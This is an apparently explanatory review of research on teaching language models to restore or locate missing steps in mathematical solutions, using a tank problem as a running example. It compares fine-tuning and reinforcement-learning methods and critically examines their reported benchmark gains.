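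This filter is the nearest thing in the method to a test for missing steps. In the complete tank solution, the model would probably write 240 − 60 = 180 after the first line, and the filter would remove it as a copy of the second. In the version with the step deleted, the same equation would differ from the next line and stay. Treating every surviving insertion as a sign of a gap would produce false alarms nearly everywhere, since a single round of insertion increased the average solution in the combined GSM8K and MATH training sets from 5.1 steps to 9.6.

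In one published example, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice that, and the question is how much more she needs. The first round of insertion added the price of the wallet, the parents' gift and a running total of $95 to the original three-line solution. The total is a useful intermediate result, but the other two additions repeat facts from the question. After a second round, the solution calculated the grandparents' gift twice.

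### What the second model gained

To measure the effect, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned further models on either the original or the expanded solutions and compared the models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. The lower three rows come from a control experiment.

| Training solutions | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, expanded | MATH, original | MATH, expanded |
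|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K + MATH | 67.55 | 73.16 | 18.32 | 21.84 |
| MathInstruct | 67.78 | 75.21 | 18.74 | 22.90 |
| MetaMathQA | 84.15 | 84.69 | 34.66 | 35.12 |
| GSM8K + MATH, rewritten by a Qwen model | 81.58 | 82.41 | 29.32 | 32.60 |
| MathInstruct, rewritten by a Qwen model | 83.32 | 86.20 | 35.90 | 37.88 |
| MetaMathQA, rewritten by a Qwen model | 84.23 | 87.57 | 35.18 | 36.98 |

A model built for mathematics wrote the inserted steps, so Llama might have improved just from training on a stronger model's text, an effect known as distillation. As a control, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model underlying their gap-filler, on NuminaMath-CoT and used it to write new solutions to the same problems. Training on those solutions raised Llama's GSM8K score from 67.55 to 81.58, about two and a half times the gain from inserting steps. Inserting steps into the new solutions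 added another 0.83 points on GSM8K and 3.28 on MATH. So insertion has some benefit of its own, but distillation could account for a good part of the rise from 67.55 to 73.16 with inserted steps.

Repeating the insertion helped further. With MathInstruct, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 67.78 to 75.21, 80.21 and 83.32 over three rounds. The average solution also grew from 273 tokens to 1,229, and from 9.7 steps to 61.2. By then the gap-filling model had written about five sixths of the steps. The final GSM8K score was the same as with the rewritten solutions in the table, but the MATH score was well below theirs, at 28.16 compared with 35.90. Having the stronger model rewrite everything seems simpler for someone who only wants a better solver. Yan and colleagues prefer insertion because it keeps steps that people have already checked.

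Yan and colleagues tried four base models with five datasets each, and the average score over four benchmarks rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Scores on single benchmarks fell more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B dropped from 55.16 to 53.00 on MATH after training on the expanded NuminaMath-CoT, but gained almost nine points on MATH from the expanded MetaMathQA. They attribute the losses to inserted content that is hard to control. They also expect little benefit for solutions that are already very detailed, such as the long reasoning of recent models.

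Adding steps is not enough to improve results. When Yan and colleagues only prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general model, to add steps to the GSM8K and MATH solutions, Llama's GSM8K score fell to 63.59. Other prompted models raised it by one or two points. The gap-filler started from a mathematical model and the prompted models did not, so the comparison cannot show how much the training in infilling helped.

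*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) later applied a similar idea to mid-training, the phase between pre-training and post-training. One model inserts thoughts into pre-training text where the reasoning is implicit. Another learns to do the same, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge.

### What the gap-filling model learned

All the scores in the table come from models that learned by ordinary fine-tuning on the longer solutions. These models never filled a gap themselves, so their scores are weak evidence about the gap-filler that wrote the added steps. Yan and colleagues also trained gap-fillers with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On the combined GSM8K and MATH data, the three sizes led to GSM8K scores of 73.09, 73.16 and 73.09. The team concludes that a small model can handle the task, but the fine-tuned model's score may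 also be too coarse a measure to show how well the gap-filler works.

The gap-filler's training data mattered more than its size. When the small version was trained on MetaMathQA instead of NuminaMath-CoT, its insertions gave Llama a score of 66.98 on GSM8K, slightly below the score with no insertions. Both versions were trained on the same task, so training a model to restore missing steps does not guarantee that the steps it adds will be useful.

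A higher score also doesn't show that the second model has learned which steps are sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose every step a program can check. For one model, they shuffled the tokens in 10% of the sentences in the training solutions. That model got 60.1% of answers right on the hardest problems, against 58.0% for a model trained on intact solutions, but none of its written solutions passed the check. The model trained on intact solutions also wrote invalid solutions for 31.6% of its correct answers on those problems. These models have only 124 million parameters, and Llama may behave differently. Still, worked solutions can evidently help a model reach correct answers without teaching it to write valid steps, let alone judge them.

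The inserted steps give more direct evidence about the gap-filler. Yan and colleagues scored solutions with a process reward model, and the average hardly changed after one round of insertions on the GSM8K and MATH data, from 0.858 to 0.873. Two of the researchers also checked 100 expanded examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with high scores from the reward model 94% of the time. Most of the insertions are therefore probably correct. The team does not report how often the model restores a removed step, which would be the clearest test of its training.

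Yan and colleagues used a separate model for this check. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% of inserted steps raised Llama's GSM8K score from 73.09 to 74.14, but discarding 30% lowered it to 72.38. The gap-filling model itself cannot reject a step, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack a robust way to verify inserted steps, so errors could accumulate over several rounds.

MathFimer doesn't train the model to judge whether steps are correct. The model is always told where to write, whereas some other methods train a model to find the gap before filling it. The training also treats every solution as correct. If someone gave the model the faulty tank solution, with 240 − 60 = 190 as the next step, its training would favour writing something that leads to 190, because none of its training examples called for an objection.

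### Infilling as repair

A more recent method, from *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), applies infilling to solutions that contain errors and uses separate software to find them. One model drafts a solution, and a verifier, either a Python program or the proof checker Lean, finds the first step that fails. The infilling model receives the steps before the failure and the next step that the verifier accepts, and rewrites the steps between them. The verifier then checks the result, and the cycle can repeat.

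The infilling model first learns from gaps between steps that the verifier has approved. It then trains on pairs of its own attempts, one that passed verification and one that failed. Unlike MathFimer's training, this provides information about which fillings are wrong, but the model still outputs only a filling. On the hardest level of MATH, the full system solved 53.7% of problems, compared with 47.3% for the best alternative. The repair cycle contributed only one percentage point. Some of the differences Cheng and colleagues state do not match their tables, so the exact margins are uncertain.

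GPT-4o's verdicts were unreliable, and using them instead of the verifier's to judge the training pairs reduced the score to 46.2%, below the 49.8% from training without any pairs. The team also tested robustness to faults, but they masked steps instead of inserting wrong ones, so the test does not show how the system handles a plausible mistake.

Such a system would struggle with a mistake that has spread to later steps. In the faulty tank solution, 190 + 30 = 220 is valid arithmetic, so a verifier that checks each line separately could accept it as the target step. The infilling model would then have to get from 60 to 190 by sound reasoning, which is impossible. Even with sound steps on both sides, the model's attempts often failed. About 41% of the roughly 312,000 attempts that the verifier rejected during training failed because they left out a necessary step.

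## Learning to find where a step is missing

MathFimer writes a step wherever someone tells it to, even if none is missing. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on MathFimer, trained a model called CoT-Bridge to find where a solution skips a step and then write the step. They call such a skip a thought leap, and say many leaps in training data occur because experts leave out steps that seem trivial to them.

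One of their examples is a problem about how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee a repeated total. The original solution gives the range of totals, 2 to 16, and then goes straight to the answer of 15 + 1 = 16 throws. The repaired solution adds the missing step, that there are 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 possible totals.

### A condition on neighbouring steps

Let s₀ be the problem and s₁ to s_n the steps of its solution. For two neighbours, V(s_i, s_{i+1}) is true if the move from one to the other is "sufficiently detailed and logically sound". A solution is complete if V is true for every pair of neighbours. If V(s_k, s_{k+1}) is false, there is a thought leap between those two steps. To repair it, the model must insert new steps r₁ to r_j for which

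V(s_k, r₁), V(r₁, r₂), …, V(r_j, s_{k+1})

are all true.

Deleting the second step of the tank solution puts 240 / 4 = 60 directly before 180 + 30 = 210. V is false for this pair because no step produces the 180. Inserting 240 − 60 = 180 between them makes V true for both resulting pairs.

In the training data, the researchers set V to false where they removed a step and treat every other transition as complete, rather than computing V with a program. The labels therefore don't indicate whether the remaining steps are logically sound, although the definition mentions soundness.

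### Training on deleted steps

The team started from ScaleQuestMath, a collection of about a million problems and solutions generated with small open models. They split the solutions at blank lines and kept those with at least six steps. They removed one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps, and one to three from longer ones. They always kept the last step, which holds the answer, but sometimes removed the first so that the model would also learn to plan a solution. They left one in five solutions intact to teach the model that sometimes nothing is missing. This produced 588,000 training examples, with 10,000 more held out for testing.

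Shorter solutions would have made the task too easy, because if a solution has two steps and the last one must stay, only the first can be missing. Removing most of a solution would have left the model writing a new solution instead of repairing an old one.

Like MathFimer, CoT-Bridge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its prompt numbers the steps, counting the problem as step 0, and includes a note that the solution may be missing several steps or none. The model must give the position of each missing step as well as its text. The tank solution is too short for the dataset, but it shows the format.

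| Steps the model reads after the problem | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1: 240 / 4 = 60. 2: 240 − 60 = 180. 3: 180 + 30 = 210 | No missing steps |
| 1: 240 / 4 = 60. 2: 180 + 30 = 210 | Between steps 1 and 2: 240 − 60 = 180 |

Many other gap-filling tasks mark where the gap is, so the model doesn't have to find it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) replaced parts of 200 correct formal proofs with labels such as GAP-1 and GAP-2. Filling these gaps can be very difficult. They removed two thirds of a proof on average, and a model got full credit for any filling that made the whole proof valid.

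Models identify missing text much more easily when the gap is marked, even when no reasoning is involved. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 66.9 to 83.3 when a placeholder marked each deleted line, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of deleting lines, the three models they tried scored at least 86.2. They suspect that attention is the cause, since a model can attend to a token that is present but not to one that is absent. The models date from 2025. Finding a missing step in a worked solution should be harder still, because the checker has no intact copy to compare it with.

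Researchers made training data for both finding and filling gaps before CoT-Bridge. In *Mind the Gap*, which is unrelated to CoT-Bridge despite its title, Stahl (2023) created 40,089 examples for the two tasks by deleting central parts of arguments from students' essays.

### How well CoT-Bridge finds the gaps

Let G be the set of true gap positions, P the set of positions that a model reports, and TP the number of positions in both. *Mind the Gap* uses these measures:

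precision = TP / |P|, recall = TP / |G|, redundancy = (|P| − TP) / |P|.

Redundancy is the share of reported gaps where no step is missing. An overall score also compares the text the model writes at each correctly found position with the text the researchers removed.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Redundancy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Bridge | 78.02 | 78.37 | 1.61 | 76.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 33.99 | 33.64 | 33.73 | 31.12 |
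| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14.15 | 12.04 | 34.13 | 10.54 |
| Fill every position | 20.96 | 79.64 | 79.04 | 75.72 |
| Fill every position, filter at 0.90 | 24.81 | 59.21 | 74.37 | 55.90 |
| Fill every position, filter at 0.80 | 7.47 | 8.65 | 32.51 | 7.84 |

These numbers probably understate how well CoT-Bridge does. By the formulas, precision and redundancy should add up to 100, but for CoT-Bridge they add up to 79.63. A method that fills every position cannot miss a gap, yet its reported recall is only 79.64. Both discrepancies would be explained if the team averaged scores over solutions and gave a zero wherever a formula would divide by zero. The complete solutions, a fifth of the test set, would then score zero on recall, limiting the average to 79.64. On this reading, CoT-Bridge found about 98% of the gaps, the larger Qwen model 42% and the smaller one 15%. CoT-Bridge would also have raised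 a false alarm on at most 8% of the complete solutions, since more would have pushed its redundancy above 1.61.

The prompted models were at a disadvantage because they had to guess what the researchers counted as a gap. A general model might reasonably accept a solution without the deleted line, or flag a different transition that the original author also left unexplained, and either would lower its score. Both Qwen models are from 2024, so the comparison provides little evidence about what current models could do with the same prompt.

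The last three rows of the table help show whether learning to fill gaps also teaches a model to find them. The team trained a second model on the same solutions but told it where each gap was, as in MathFimer. They then had it write a step between every pair of neighbouring steps and discarded those above a similarity threshold. The model filled the true gaps well, with text nearly as close to the original as CoT-Bridge's. But filtering could not separate the needed steps from the superfluous ones, and precision stayed below 25 at every threshold. At MathFimer's threshold of 0.80, the filter discarded about nine tenths of the needed steps, though the two teams may measure similarity differently.

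A model can therefore be good at restoring missing steps without its fillings showing where steps are missing. CoT-Bridge learned to locate the gaps from training examples that asked for their positions and included complete solutions. However, the similarity filter is a crude way to detect gaps, and the gap-filler might have done better if the researchers had used its confidence in each filling.

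### What the added steps do for other models

Xu, Yan and colleagues first tested how much missing steps in the training data hurt a model. They removed steps from MetaMathQA solutions and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them for 200 updates. The model scored 67.63 on GSM8K when trained on intact solutions, 62.77 with one step removed from each solution, 60.35 with two and 39.80 with three. The 27.83% loss that the paper highlights is the difference between the first and last of these scores, in percentage points. This difference depends a good deal on when training stops, since it ranged from 22 to 41 points over the last ten measurements.

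They then used CoT-Bridge to repair MetaMathQA and NuminaMath-CoT, and fine-tuned two models on the original and repaired solutions. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on NuminaMath-CoT, whose average over six benchmarks rose 5.87 points to 49.74. Almost half of that gain came from AMC23, a competition set with only 40 problems, where the score rose 15.63 points. The average gain on the other five benchmarks was 3.9 points.

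For the other three combinations, the table also shows results when the model that requires a position as input added steps at random places.

| Model and training solutions | Original | Steps at random positions | Steps at detected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | 33.06 | 34.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | 44.37 | 45.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath-CoT | 52.87 | 53.51 | 56.26 |

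This is a better control than MathFimer's, because the same base model learned from the same solutions in both cases. Choosing the position seems to help, but random positions gave some of the benefit. When Llama was trained on NuminaMath-CoT, random positions gave 33.75 on AMC23, close to the 35.63 from detected gaps, and did slightly better than detected gaps on olympiad problems. Prompting the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair the NuminaMath-CoT solutions raised Llama's average by 4.54 points, although Qwen had located few of the test gaps. On MetaMathQA, its repairs lowered Llama's average by 1.98 points.

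The scores may also be noisy. CoT-Bridge added 1.63 million steps to NuminaMath-CoT, and the researchers tested removing them by position. Removing the 906,000 steps added in the middle of solutions lowered the Qwen model's average by 3.41 points, and removing the 31,000 added at the end, under 2% of the total, lowered it by 3.04. So few steps are unlikely to matter that much, so the average may well vary by a few points between training runs. That is about the size of the gain from repairing the solutions. However, all four combinations improved, which makes it less likely that chance explains the whole effect.

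The benefit extended to some reasoning outside mathematics. On five sets of logic problems, training on the repaired NuminaMath-CoT raised Llama's average from 52.61 to 55.60 and the Qwen model's from 50.06 to 51.05. However, the Qwen model's score fell from 74.07 to 71.11 on one of the sets, FOLIO, which tests first-order logic in everyday language. These scores measure how well the models solved problems, and the researchers did not have CoT-Bridge look for gaps in logical arguments.

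### Gaps of another kind, and false steps

The detection test and the training data used the same deletion procedure on solutions from the same collection. Experts omit steps they find obvious, whereas the procedure removes steps at random, including ones no expert would skip. Random deletion may also leave clues that have little to do with reasoning, such as a reference to a deleted equation. Finding 98% of these gaps therefore does not guarantee finding the ones that people leave.

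The evidence for the gaps in MetaMathQA and NuminaMath-CoT is indirect. A process reward model scored 83.5% of the steps added to NuminaMath-CoT above 0.9, compared with 53.5% of the steps from the prompted 72-billion-parameter model. This suggests that most of the added steps are correct, but not that the solutions needed them. About 43% of the added steps come at the start of a solution, where they typically restate the goal or outline a plan, and readers could disagree about whether anything was missing there.

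The test also contained no false steps. Suppose CoT-Bridge reads the faulty tank solution, in which 240 − 60 = 190 leads to 220. The only outputs it has learned are to say that nothing is missing or to insert something. If it outputs "No missing steps", the error passes unnoticed. If it reports a gap before the faulty line, it may, like MathFimer, write a step that leads to 190, perhaps a remark that 10 litres stayed behind in the tank. The repaired solution would then be more convincing than the original and just as wrong. (Leniency towards unjustified steps is a wider problem in models that judge other authors' work.)

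A more hopeful possibility is that CoT-Bridge flags a false step as a gap, because the steps before it do not lead there. A user could then ignore the text CoT-Bridge writes and treat the location of the gap as a warning. Running it on ProcessBench would show how often its reported gaps coincide with first errors, but Xu, Yan and colleagues tested it only on deleted steps.

### Are omissions harder to notice than other errors?

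Training on omissions is most useful if people and models tend to overlook them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared omissions with contradictions and hallucinations, using explanations of moral judgments instead of mathematics. They had GPT-4V write sound explanations for 400 scenarios, each with an image and a short text. To create an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the text around the gap so that it still read smoothly. For a contradiction, they made a step conflict with an earlier one, and for a hallucination, they added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text.

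Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. The researchers also tested how the wording of the question affected a model acting as judge. The table gives the percentage of explanations in which the participants and the model reported an error.

| Explanation | People | Judge, general question | Judge, error types defined | Judge, told to check for omissions |
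|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Omission | 39.4 | 31 | 79 | 90 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 75 | 98 | 82 |
| Hallucination | 66.3 | 82 | 99 | 80 |

A later version of the study compared six models that read images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They caught 30 to 68% of the omissions, 70 to 94% of the contradictions and 50 to 88% of the hallucinations. Detection of omissions was also unstable. When asked about each explanation in a smaller set five times, the model caught every contradiction every time but caught only 42% of the omissions at least once.

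Some participants may have noticed the missing sentence but not counted it as an error because they thought it too obvious to need stating. This is hard to rule out when the question is only whether there is an "error". Participants who reported no error in a flawed explanation trusted the model about as much as those who had read a sound one.

The judge's results suggest that much of the difficulty is knowing what to look for. Defining the error types raised detection of omissions from 31% to 79% without adding false alarms. A developer should try that before training a new model, since it takes only a few extra sentences in the prompt. When told to check specifically for omissions, the judge caught a few more, but its false alarms rose to 50% and it became worse at spotting contradictions and hallucinations. Training a model only on omissions could have a similar side effect, though CoT-Bridge's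 complete examples should at least limit the false alarms.

The same weakness appears in other work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models reviewing answer keys caught incorrect answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways to have a model check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. When a note contained added or altered content, the model scored it below an intact version in 79 to 94% of pairs. When a note was missing a fact, the model scored it lower in only 50 to 63% of pairs, where 50% is chance.

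Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It caught 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms, while the best of the eight designs that could be adjusted to so few false alarms caught 8.3% with 6.5% false alarms. This gives some support to the idea that being able to produce missing content helps a model notice its absence. Fox works at Composo, whose own judge was among those tested. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty Park and colleagues found in people may not be general.

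Results in mathematics are mixed. In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), models had the most trouble with calculation errors, averaging 26.3% across tasks that involved identifying and correcting them. Missing steps were the hardest type to name, at 2.9%. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from GSM8K solutions and asked four small models whether the answer followed. They passed 78 to 99% of these solutions. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 4.7% of them, compared with 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact and 2.0% of intact ones. The models were not asked whether every step was present, so passing a solution is defensible when the reader can easily supply the missing step, as in the tank example.

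Madiraju also found that a model with about two billion parameters still reached the right answer 77.5% of the time when an intermediate value was missing from the middle of a solution, but only 22.5% of the time when the value was wrong. The model flagged only 34% of the wrong values. For small models doing arithmetic, training on omissions may therefore improve detection of missing values, which do less harm, without improving detection of wrong ones.

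## Rewarding reconstruction with reinforcement learning

MathFimer and CoT-Bridge learned to fill gaps by imitating the original steps token by token. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A reconstruction reward measures how closely the restored part matches the original and leaves the model free to reason in its own words before filling the gap.

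### What a final-answer reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning for mathematics usually rewards only the final answer. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares the solutions with each other. If r_i is the reward of solution i, every token in that solution gets the same score,

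A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the tank problem and only one reaches 210. Every token of that attempt scores about 1.73, and every token of the other three scores about −0.58. If a failed attempt starts correctly with 240 / 4 = 60 and goes wrong in the second line, training discourages both lines equally. It also encourages any wrong step in a solution that happens to reach the right answer. When all attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Proofs are harder still to use, because they have no final answer for a program to check.

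### Hidden formulas and shuffled steps

In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*, Wang, Gao and Ke (2025) tried to get a reward from the steps themselves without paying people to label them. Their method, MR-RLVR, trains a model first on two kinds of exercise made from worked solutions, then on final answers.

The solutions came from DeepTheorem, a collection of proofs, and DeepMath, a collection of computational problems. Many DeepMath solutions checked their own results along the way, which could give away a hidden formula, so the team had an OpenAI model rewrite them without the checks. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, then listed the key formulas and theorem names in each solution, and placeholders replaced them. The team kept only solutions with at least seven blanks, to avoid trivial exercises. The model in training reads the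 damaged solution, reasons about it, and lists its fillings in order. Only the fillings count towards the reward,

r_mask = (1/h) × [Match(m̂₁, m₁) + … + Match(m̂_h, m_h)],

where h is the number of blanks scored, m̂_k is the model's filling and m_k the original. A program that compares mathematical expressions calculates the match, with similarity of the text as a fallback.

In the other exercise, the model reads the steps of a solution in shuffled order and must restore the original order. If n is the number of steps, the reward is

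r_order = 1 − (number of steps in the wrong position) / n.

Suppose all three equations of the tank solution are blank, and the model fills them with 240 / 4 = 60, 240 × 3/4 = 180 and 180 + 30 = 210. If the second equation doesn't count as a match, the reward is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67, although every equation is true. If the model instead has to reorder the three original lines and puts the last one first, all three are in the wrong position and the reward is 0, even though the first two are still in the right order.

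The second stage uses 5,000 computational problems from the first-stage data and rewards only correct final answers.

### Gains of a point or two

The team compared MR-RLVR with GRPO on final answers alone, using Qwen2.5-3B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Scores are the percentage of correct answers across 64 attempts per problem. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions.

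| Model | Test | Final answers only | MR-RLVR | Gain in points | Relative gain in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME24 | 5.63 | 6.30 | 0.67 | 12.04% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME25 | 2.03 | 2.76 | 0.73 | 35.98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AMC23 | 36.13 | 40.82 | 4.69 | 12.98% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 63.30 | 65.87 | 2.57 | 4.06% |
| Distilled 1.5B | AIME24 | 18.70 | 19.43 | 0.73 | 3.90% |
| Distilled 1.5B | AIME25 | 15.94 | 17.24 | 1.30 | 8.17% |
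| Distilled 1.5B | AMC23 | 62.30 | 63.01 | 0.71 | 1.14% |
| Distilled 1.5B | MATH500 | 78.05 | 78.51 | 0.46 | 0.59% |

The paper's main result is an average relative gain of 9.86%, or 1.5 points. Almost half of that average comes from Qwen's 36% relative gain on AIME25. That gain is a rise from about 39 to 53 correct attempts out of 1,920 (30 problems with 64 attempts each).

Some results show no gain. Pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, fell from 17.29 to 15.43 for Qwen on AIME24. Wang and colleagues attribute this to variance in sampling, which could equally explain some of the gains. In separate runs with 1,000 training samples, the distilled model scored 11.09 on AIME24 with or without MR-RLVR. With 3,000 samples, it scored 16.56 with MR-RLVR and 16.67 without. Its Pass@8 was higher with MR-RLVR in both cases, by 3.15 and 3.75 points.

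The baseline probably received much less training than MR-RLVR, whose first stage went through 20,000 exercises three times and whose second stage went through 5,000 problems three times. The paper mentions no extra training for the baseline to make up for the first stage. If the baseline had only the second stage, MR-RLVR trained on five times as much material, including worked solutions to the problems used in the second stage. *RLP* (2025), which rewards reasoning that makes the next token easier to predict, reports gains over baselines given equal compute, which is a fairer comparison.

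Extra reinforcement learning can improve mathematics scores even when the text is not mathematical. In *PretrainZero*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models to restore words hidden in Wikipedia articles, rewarding only exact matches. This extended the approach of Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), who rewarded correct predictions of the next token in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. Restoring randomly chosen words raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests from 42.5 to 47.9. The average reached 53.1 when the model also learned to choose which words to hide. It earned a higher reward for choosing words it failed to restore more often, but none if every attempt failed. Most of the advantage disappeared after further training on questions with checkable answers. The model that had chosen its own words then scored 2.8 points higher than the one without Wikipedia training,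 and the model trained on random words scored 0.5 points higher than that same baseline. MR-RLVR's gains are of a similar size, so they need not come from learning how mathematical steps fit together.

Wang and colleagues also do not report results for masking without reordering, so nobody can tell how much of the gain, if any, came from filling gaps.

### True fillings that lose and unsound steps that win

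Wang and colleagues give one example of each exercise, and both reveal weaknesses in the reward. In the masking example, the task is to find a number A that satisfies an equation combining addition with XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ. The model restored two formulas correctly, but in the third it wrote XOR where the original had a plus sign. The two operations give the same result for these numbers, so the equation is true, but Wang and colleagues mark it as wrong. This is defensible, since the surrounding text introduces the formula as the result of an addition.

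The original solution has a more serious fault. It concludes that A is 0x81010100 (a number in base 16), but A = 0 also satisfies the equation. The solution correctly argues that only four of A's binary digits can be 1, then sets all four to 1 without justification. A model that noticed this and wrote A = 0 would lose credit.

The reordering example is a six-step proof of a rule for moving a derivative inside an integral. The model restored the original order. If it had swapped the third and fourth steps, the reward would have been 0.67, even though neither step depends on the other and the proof works in either order.

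The fourth step of this proof is also unjustified. It assumes that a single integrable function bounds certain ratios, which the problem doesn't guarantee. Without that assumption, the claim is false. For example, let f(x, y) be 1 when y < x and 0 otherwise, with both x and y between 0 and 1. The derivative of f with respect to x is zero for every y except y = x, so the integral of the derivative is zero. But the integral of f over y is x, whose derivative is 1. A good checker would object to the fourth step, but the model receives full reward for putting it in fourth place.

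A model can earn the full reward for restoring a faulty argument, as these examples show, but two examples are too few to tell how common such arguments are in the training data.

A model can also earn the reward by recall, without following the argument, because many of the blanks are theorem names or standard formulas. In the faulty proof, a limit and a bound come just before the "Dominated Convergence Theorem", and a model that has read many such proofs could supply the name whether or not the bound was justified. The hidden text may also appear elsewhere in the solution, where the model could copy it. *MMRPT* (2025), which trains models to restore words in image captions, guards against copying by hiding one item at a time and only where it first occurs.

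Reordering shuffled steps depends more directly on which steps support which, so it may be better preparation for judging a step. Final-answer training does little to encourage a model to track these dependencies. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that models can get the answer from a chain of reasoning almost as well after its lines have been shuffled. *CRoS* (2026) rewards a solution if shuffling its steps makes its answer less likely. That encourages answers that depend on the reasoning, but the reasoning may still be wrong.

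### Matching the meaning or the wording

Other reconstruction rewards differ in how they define a match. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLPT, which trains models to predict either the next sentence of a text or a hidden sentence from the text on both sides. Another language model judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the original, so rewording is not penalized. At first the judge required the prediction to have exactly the same content as the original sentence. This was too strict, because sentences range from a single formula to a whole derivation, and the model often wrote the content of several sentences at once. The judge now accepts a prediction that matches the beginning of the text that follows.

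Using RLPT before final-answer training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 27.6 to 29.9 on AIME24 and from 89.1 to 90.6 on MATH-500. Li and colleagues do not report separate results for hidden sentences. Their judge would still reject a valid step with different content, such as 240 × 3/4 = 180 in place of 240 − 60 = 180.

SRL, from Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, rewards similar wording. The model reads the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons privately, and writes the next step. It doesn't see any later steps. The reward is

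R = 2M / T,

where M is the length of the matching passages in the two steps and T is their combined length. Output in the wrong format gets −1. Applying the formula character by character to the second step of the tank solution gives these rewards.

| The model's step | True? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 240 − 60 = 180 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 240 − 60 = 190 | No | 0.93 |
| 240 × 3/4 = 180 | Yes | 0.76 |

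The false step receives a higher reward than the true step that uses a different method. In a longer step, a wrong digit would reduce the reward even less. MR-RLVR's fallback on text similarity could have the same effect.

SRL nevertheless produced better solvers, so a reward can improve problem solving even when it is a poor measure of whether a step is true. After SRL on about 1,000 hard problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 27.6 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.5 after final-answer training and 24.6 with no further training. Adding final-answer training after SRL raised the average to 28.3. Scoring whole solutions instead of single steps gave 25.9. The gain also depended on discarding exercises where all the model's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without that filter, SRL averaged only 24.7.

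### Avoiding the need for a match

Newer methods keep the blanks but no longer score how closely a filling resembles the original. *Hide to Guide* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a hint, which is an expert solution with the numbers hidden, and rewards only the final answer, so any valid line of reasoning can earn full credit. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 47.6 on six mathematics tests with no hints, 41.0 with complete expert solutions and 50.3 with the numbers hidden. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop with complete solutions to the model copying from them instead of learning to reason. Hiding the same amount of text at random did not help.

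*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turned gap-filling into multiple choice. GPT-5 hid several important steps in a row and wrote plausible but wrong alternatives, and the model in training had to pick the original. Lu and colleagues had considered having the model write the missing steps and another model judge them. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had long reinforcement learning training failed every attempt on more than 83% of those exercises, largely because it ignored the blank and solved the problem from scratch.

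With only three options, the same model tended to look for flaws in the options instead of working out the missing step. Lu and colleagues regarded this as a shortcut and used nine options to make it less effective. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) tries to block the same shortcut with more convincing wrong options. But looking for flaws in a proposed step is close to the skill error detection requires, though neither group set out to train it. Picking the best of several options is also easier than deciding whether a single step is sound, because the model knows one option must be right.

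Golden Goose has a better baseline than MR-RLVR. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's mathematics scores rose by 2.71 points after another 1,100 GPU hours of training with the new exercises included, and by 0.63 points after the same amount of training on the old data alone. Practice in choosing missing steps therefore seems to help the model solve problems, although part of the gain may come from fresh material written by a stronger model.

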